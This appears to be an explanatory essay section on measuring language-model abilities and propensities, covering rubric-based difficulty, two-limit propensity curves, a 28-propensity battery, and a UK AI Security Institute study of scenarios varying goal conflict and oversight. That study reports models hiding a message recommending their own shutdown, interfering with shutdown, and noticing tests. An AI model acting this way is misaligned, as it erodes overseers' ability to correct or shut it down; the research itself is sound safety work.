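Suppose that every curve is equally steep and that benchmark X has a fixed difficulty of 0. Model B scores 73% on X and 50% on benchmark Y, which puts both B's capability and Y's difficulty at 1. Model A was tested only on Y and scored 50%, so its capability is also 1. Then we add model C, which scores 50% on X and 73% on Y. C's scores are the reverse of B's, so the best estimate of Y's difficulty is now 0, the same as X's. Model A's capability falls from 1 to 0, although none of its answers have changed.

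In ADeLe, a question's difficulty comes from the rubric, so model A's measured ability would stay the same if the other models changed. ADeLe can also measure an ability that all current models have to the same degree, which a component analysis would miss.

Researchers disagree over whether language models have one, two or three factors. The ADeLe Team attributes this to changing sets of models and a lack of varied tests, but it is also partly because researchers used different rules to decide how many factors to keep. ADeLe avoids the problem of a changing set of models, but the abilities it reports could still change with a different rater, rubric or set of questions.

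### A tendency can be too strong or too weak

More of a capability is usually better, but either too much or too little of a propensity can cause failure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that prefers red and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a much stronger preference does.

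Each question therefore has a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u on a scale from −3 to +3. A model should usually succeed if its tendency θ lies between them. The probability of success is

P = A · σ(a′(θ − b_l)) · σ(a′(b_u − θ))

The first logistic curve falls towards zero when the tendency is too low, and the second when it is too high. With r as half the distance between the limits and a as the basic steepness, the other two terms are

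a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

A = 1/σ(a′r)²

These make the probability exactly 1 halfway between the limits and usually about 0.5 at each limit. For example, with limits of −1 and 3 and a = 1, a model with a tendency of 1 always succeeds. A model with a tendency at either limit has a 54% chance of success, and one with a tendency of −2 has a 17% chance. If there is no upper limit, the equation becomes the ordinary curve for a capability.

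One question can't show whether a model's tendency is too strong or too weak, because models at −1 and 3 have the same chance of success on it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore use many questions with different limits and find the θ that makes one model's successes and failures most likely.

The tests covered twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, with the rest drawn from six openly available families. The four tendencies were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. Each tendency had about 250 easy multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4.1 used rubrics to set the limits. Seven system prompts instructed each model to show a tendency at levels from −3 to +3.

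The measured tendency usually followed the prompt. The correlation between the requested and measured levels was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency. For extraversion, only four of the twelve models reached 0.9, and a Nemotron model's correlation was 0.12. Some estimates failed. When a prompt told o1 to be extremely cautious about answering, its estimated level was −13.68, with an uncertainty of 393.

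These tests show that the method can detect a change that researchers deliberately cause. They also show that the same weights can produce very different values under different prompts, so a measured tendency belongs to a model under a particular prompt. The result without a system prompt describes the model's default behaviour, which another prompt might easily change.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then tested whether adding propensities improves predictions based on capabilities. On six benchmarks not designed to measure propensities, adding them raised AUROC by 0.019 when the benchmark was new to the predictor, and predictions improved for ten of the twelve models. On familiar benchmarks the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. Because the predictor received ratings of the questions rather than the models' measured tendencies, the gain doesn't directly show that a tendency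 measured on one set of questions predicts behaviour on another.

### A battery of 28 propensities

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the approach to 28 propensities, including altruism, need for power and Machiavellianism. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 questions with intended limits, and GPT-5.1 then rated them without access to those limits.

The two sets of limits matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. The share of exact matches ranged from 62.1% for cooperativeness to 6.2% for psychopathy. An error of one level matters on a seven-level scale. The comparison also tests only whether two language models interpret the rubrics alike, and Romero and colleagues point out that there are no correct answers to compare either set with.

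Every intended range extends to one end of the scale, such as −2 to +3. A single question can therefore detect too much of a tendency or too little, but not both, so finding a model's position requires both kinds of question. The paper has not yet used the battery for this and reports no model's propensities. The battery also treats the need for power and the value placed on power as separate, as psychologists do for people, although nobody knows whether they are separate in language models.

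### Changing one feature of a situation at a time

The UK AI Security Institute uses a method that doesn't need demand ratings. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built eleven scenarios in which a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting the model down. They varied twelve features of each scenario, including whether the model's goals conflicted with people's, whether someone would review its actions, and how much irrelevant text it had to read. They collected 628,653 results from 23 models.

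For each model and scenario, they fitted the equation

log(P / (1 − P)) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

P is the probability of the unwanted action, b sets its baseline, and c₁(F₁) is the effect of the first feature. The equation uses odds, P/(1 − P), because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 33% to 50%, or 5% to about 10%.

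The researchers chose the features at random and independently of one another, so the estimates measure each feature's average causal effect on a particular model's behaviour. When they analysed several models together, they gave each model its own baseline in every scenario, so that differences in the models' overall rates of misbehaviour could not be mistaken for the effect of a feature. The equation assumes that the effects add up. If a threat mattered only when there was also a conflict of goals, the equation would give a single average effect for the threat across cases with and without the conflict.

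Measuring how a model's behaviour changes across situations can distinguish explanations that a single rate can't. A model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown may care little about survival, or it may just avoid interfering with any process that people have set up. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest comparing situations where interference would work with situations where it wouldn't, because a model motivated by survival should interfere more when it can succeed.

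Whether an action would work had only a small effect on the models' behaviour in their scenarios, which is some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive the models. But this feature was often less obvious than the others, and the models may not have noticed it. Giving a model a goal, or putting its goals in conflict with people's, had more consistent effects. When either made a clear difference for a model in a scenario, it increased the unwanted behaviour 92% of the time.

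Other effects depended on the developer. Adding more irrelevant text increased unwanted behaviour in Anthropic's models, decreased it in Meta's and barely changed it in Google's. An average over all the models would hide these differences.

### From a behavioural profile to a disposition

These methods can test the disposition reading directly, because they record what one model does in many situations. If that reading is right, a tendency measured with multiple-choice questions about money should also appear when the model does other kinds of work.

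The UK scenarios provide some of this evidence, but they may not represent ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues saw almost no unwanted behaviour at first and had to change the scenarios to produce it. To avoid favouring the effects they expected, they tested those changes on random combinations of features. Some models' responses also included comments that the scenario was a test. In the Claude 4.5 models, a conflict of goals made such comments more likely, so the conflict could have changed their behaviour partly by making them more likely to treat the scenario as a test.

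A consistent effect can also have a harmless explanation. In one scenario, a user asked for an email opposing a decision to buy computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no conflict of goals, but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one. This counted as unwanted behaviour because the decision was urgent, but the models may only have been cautious.

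Small changes in wording are another difficulty. Zhou and colleagues note that a model can answer two versions of a question differently even when both have the same demand ratings. A measured ability may therefore depend partly on phrasing, so it is safer to ask each question in several wordings.

None of these measurements can establish the mechanism reading. A model could have an ability of 4 in natural science because it has memorised thousands of separate facts or because it can work out many answers from a few principles. Järviniemi and colleagues describe their method as behaviourist because it doesn't include an explicit account of what a model believes or how it makes decisions.
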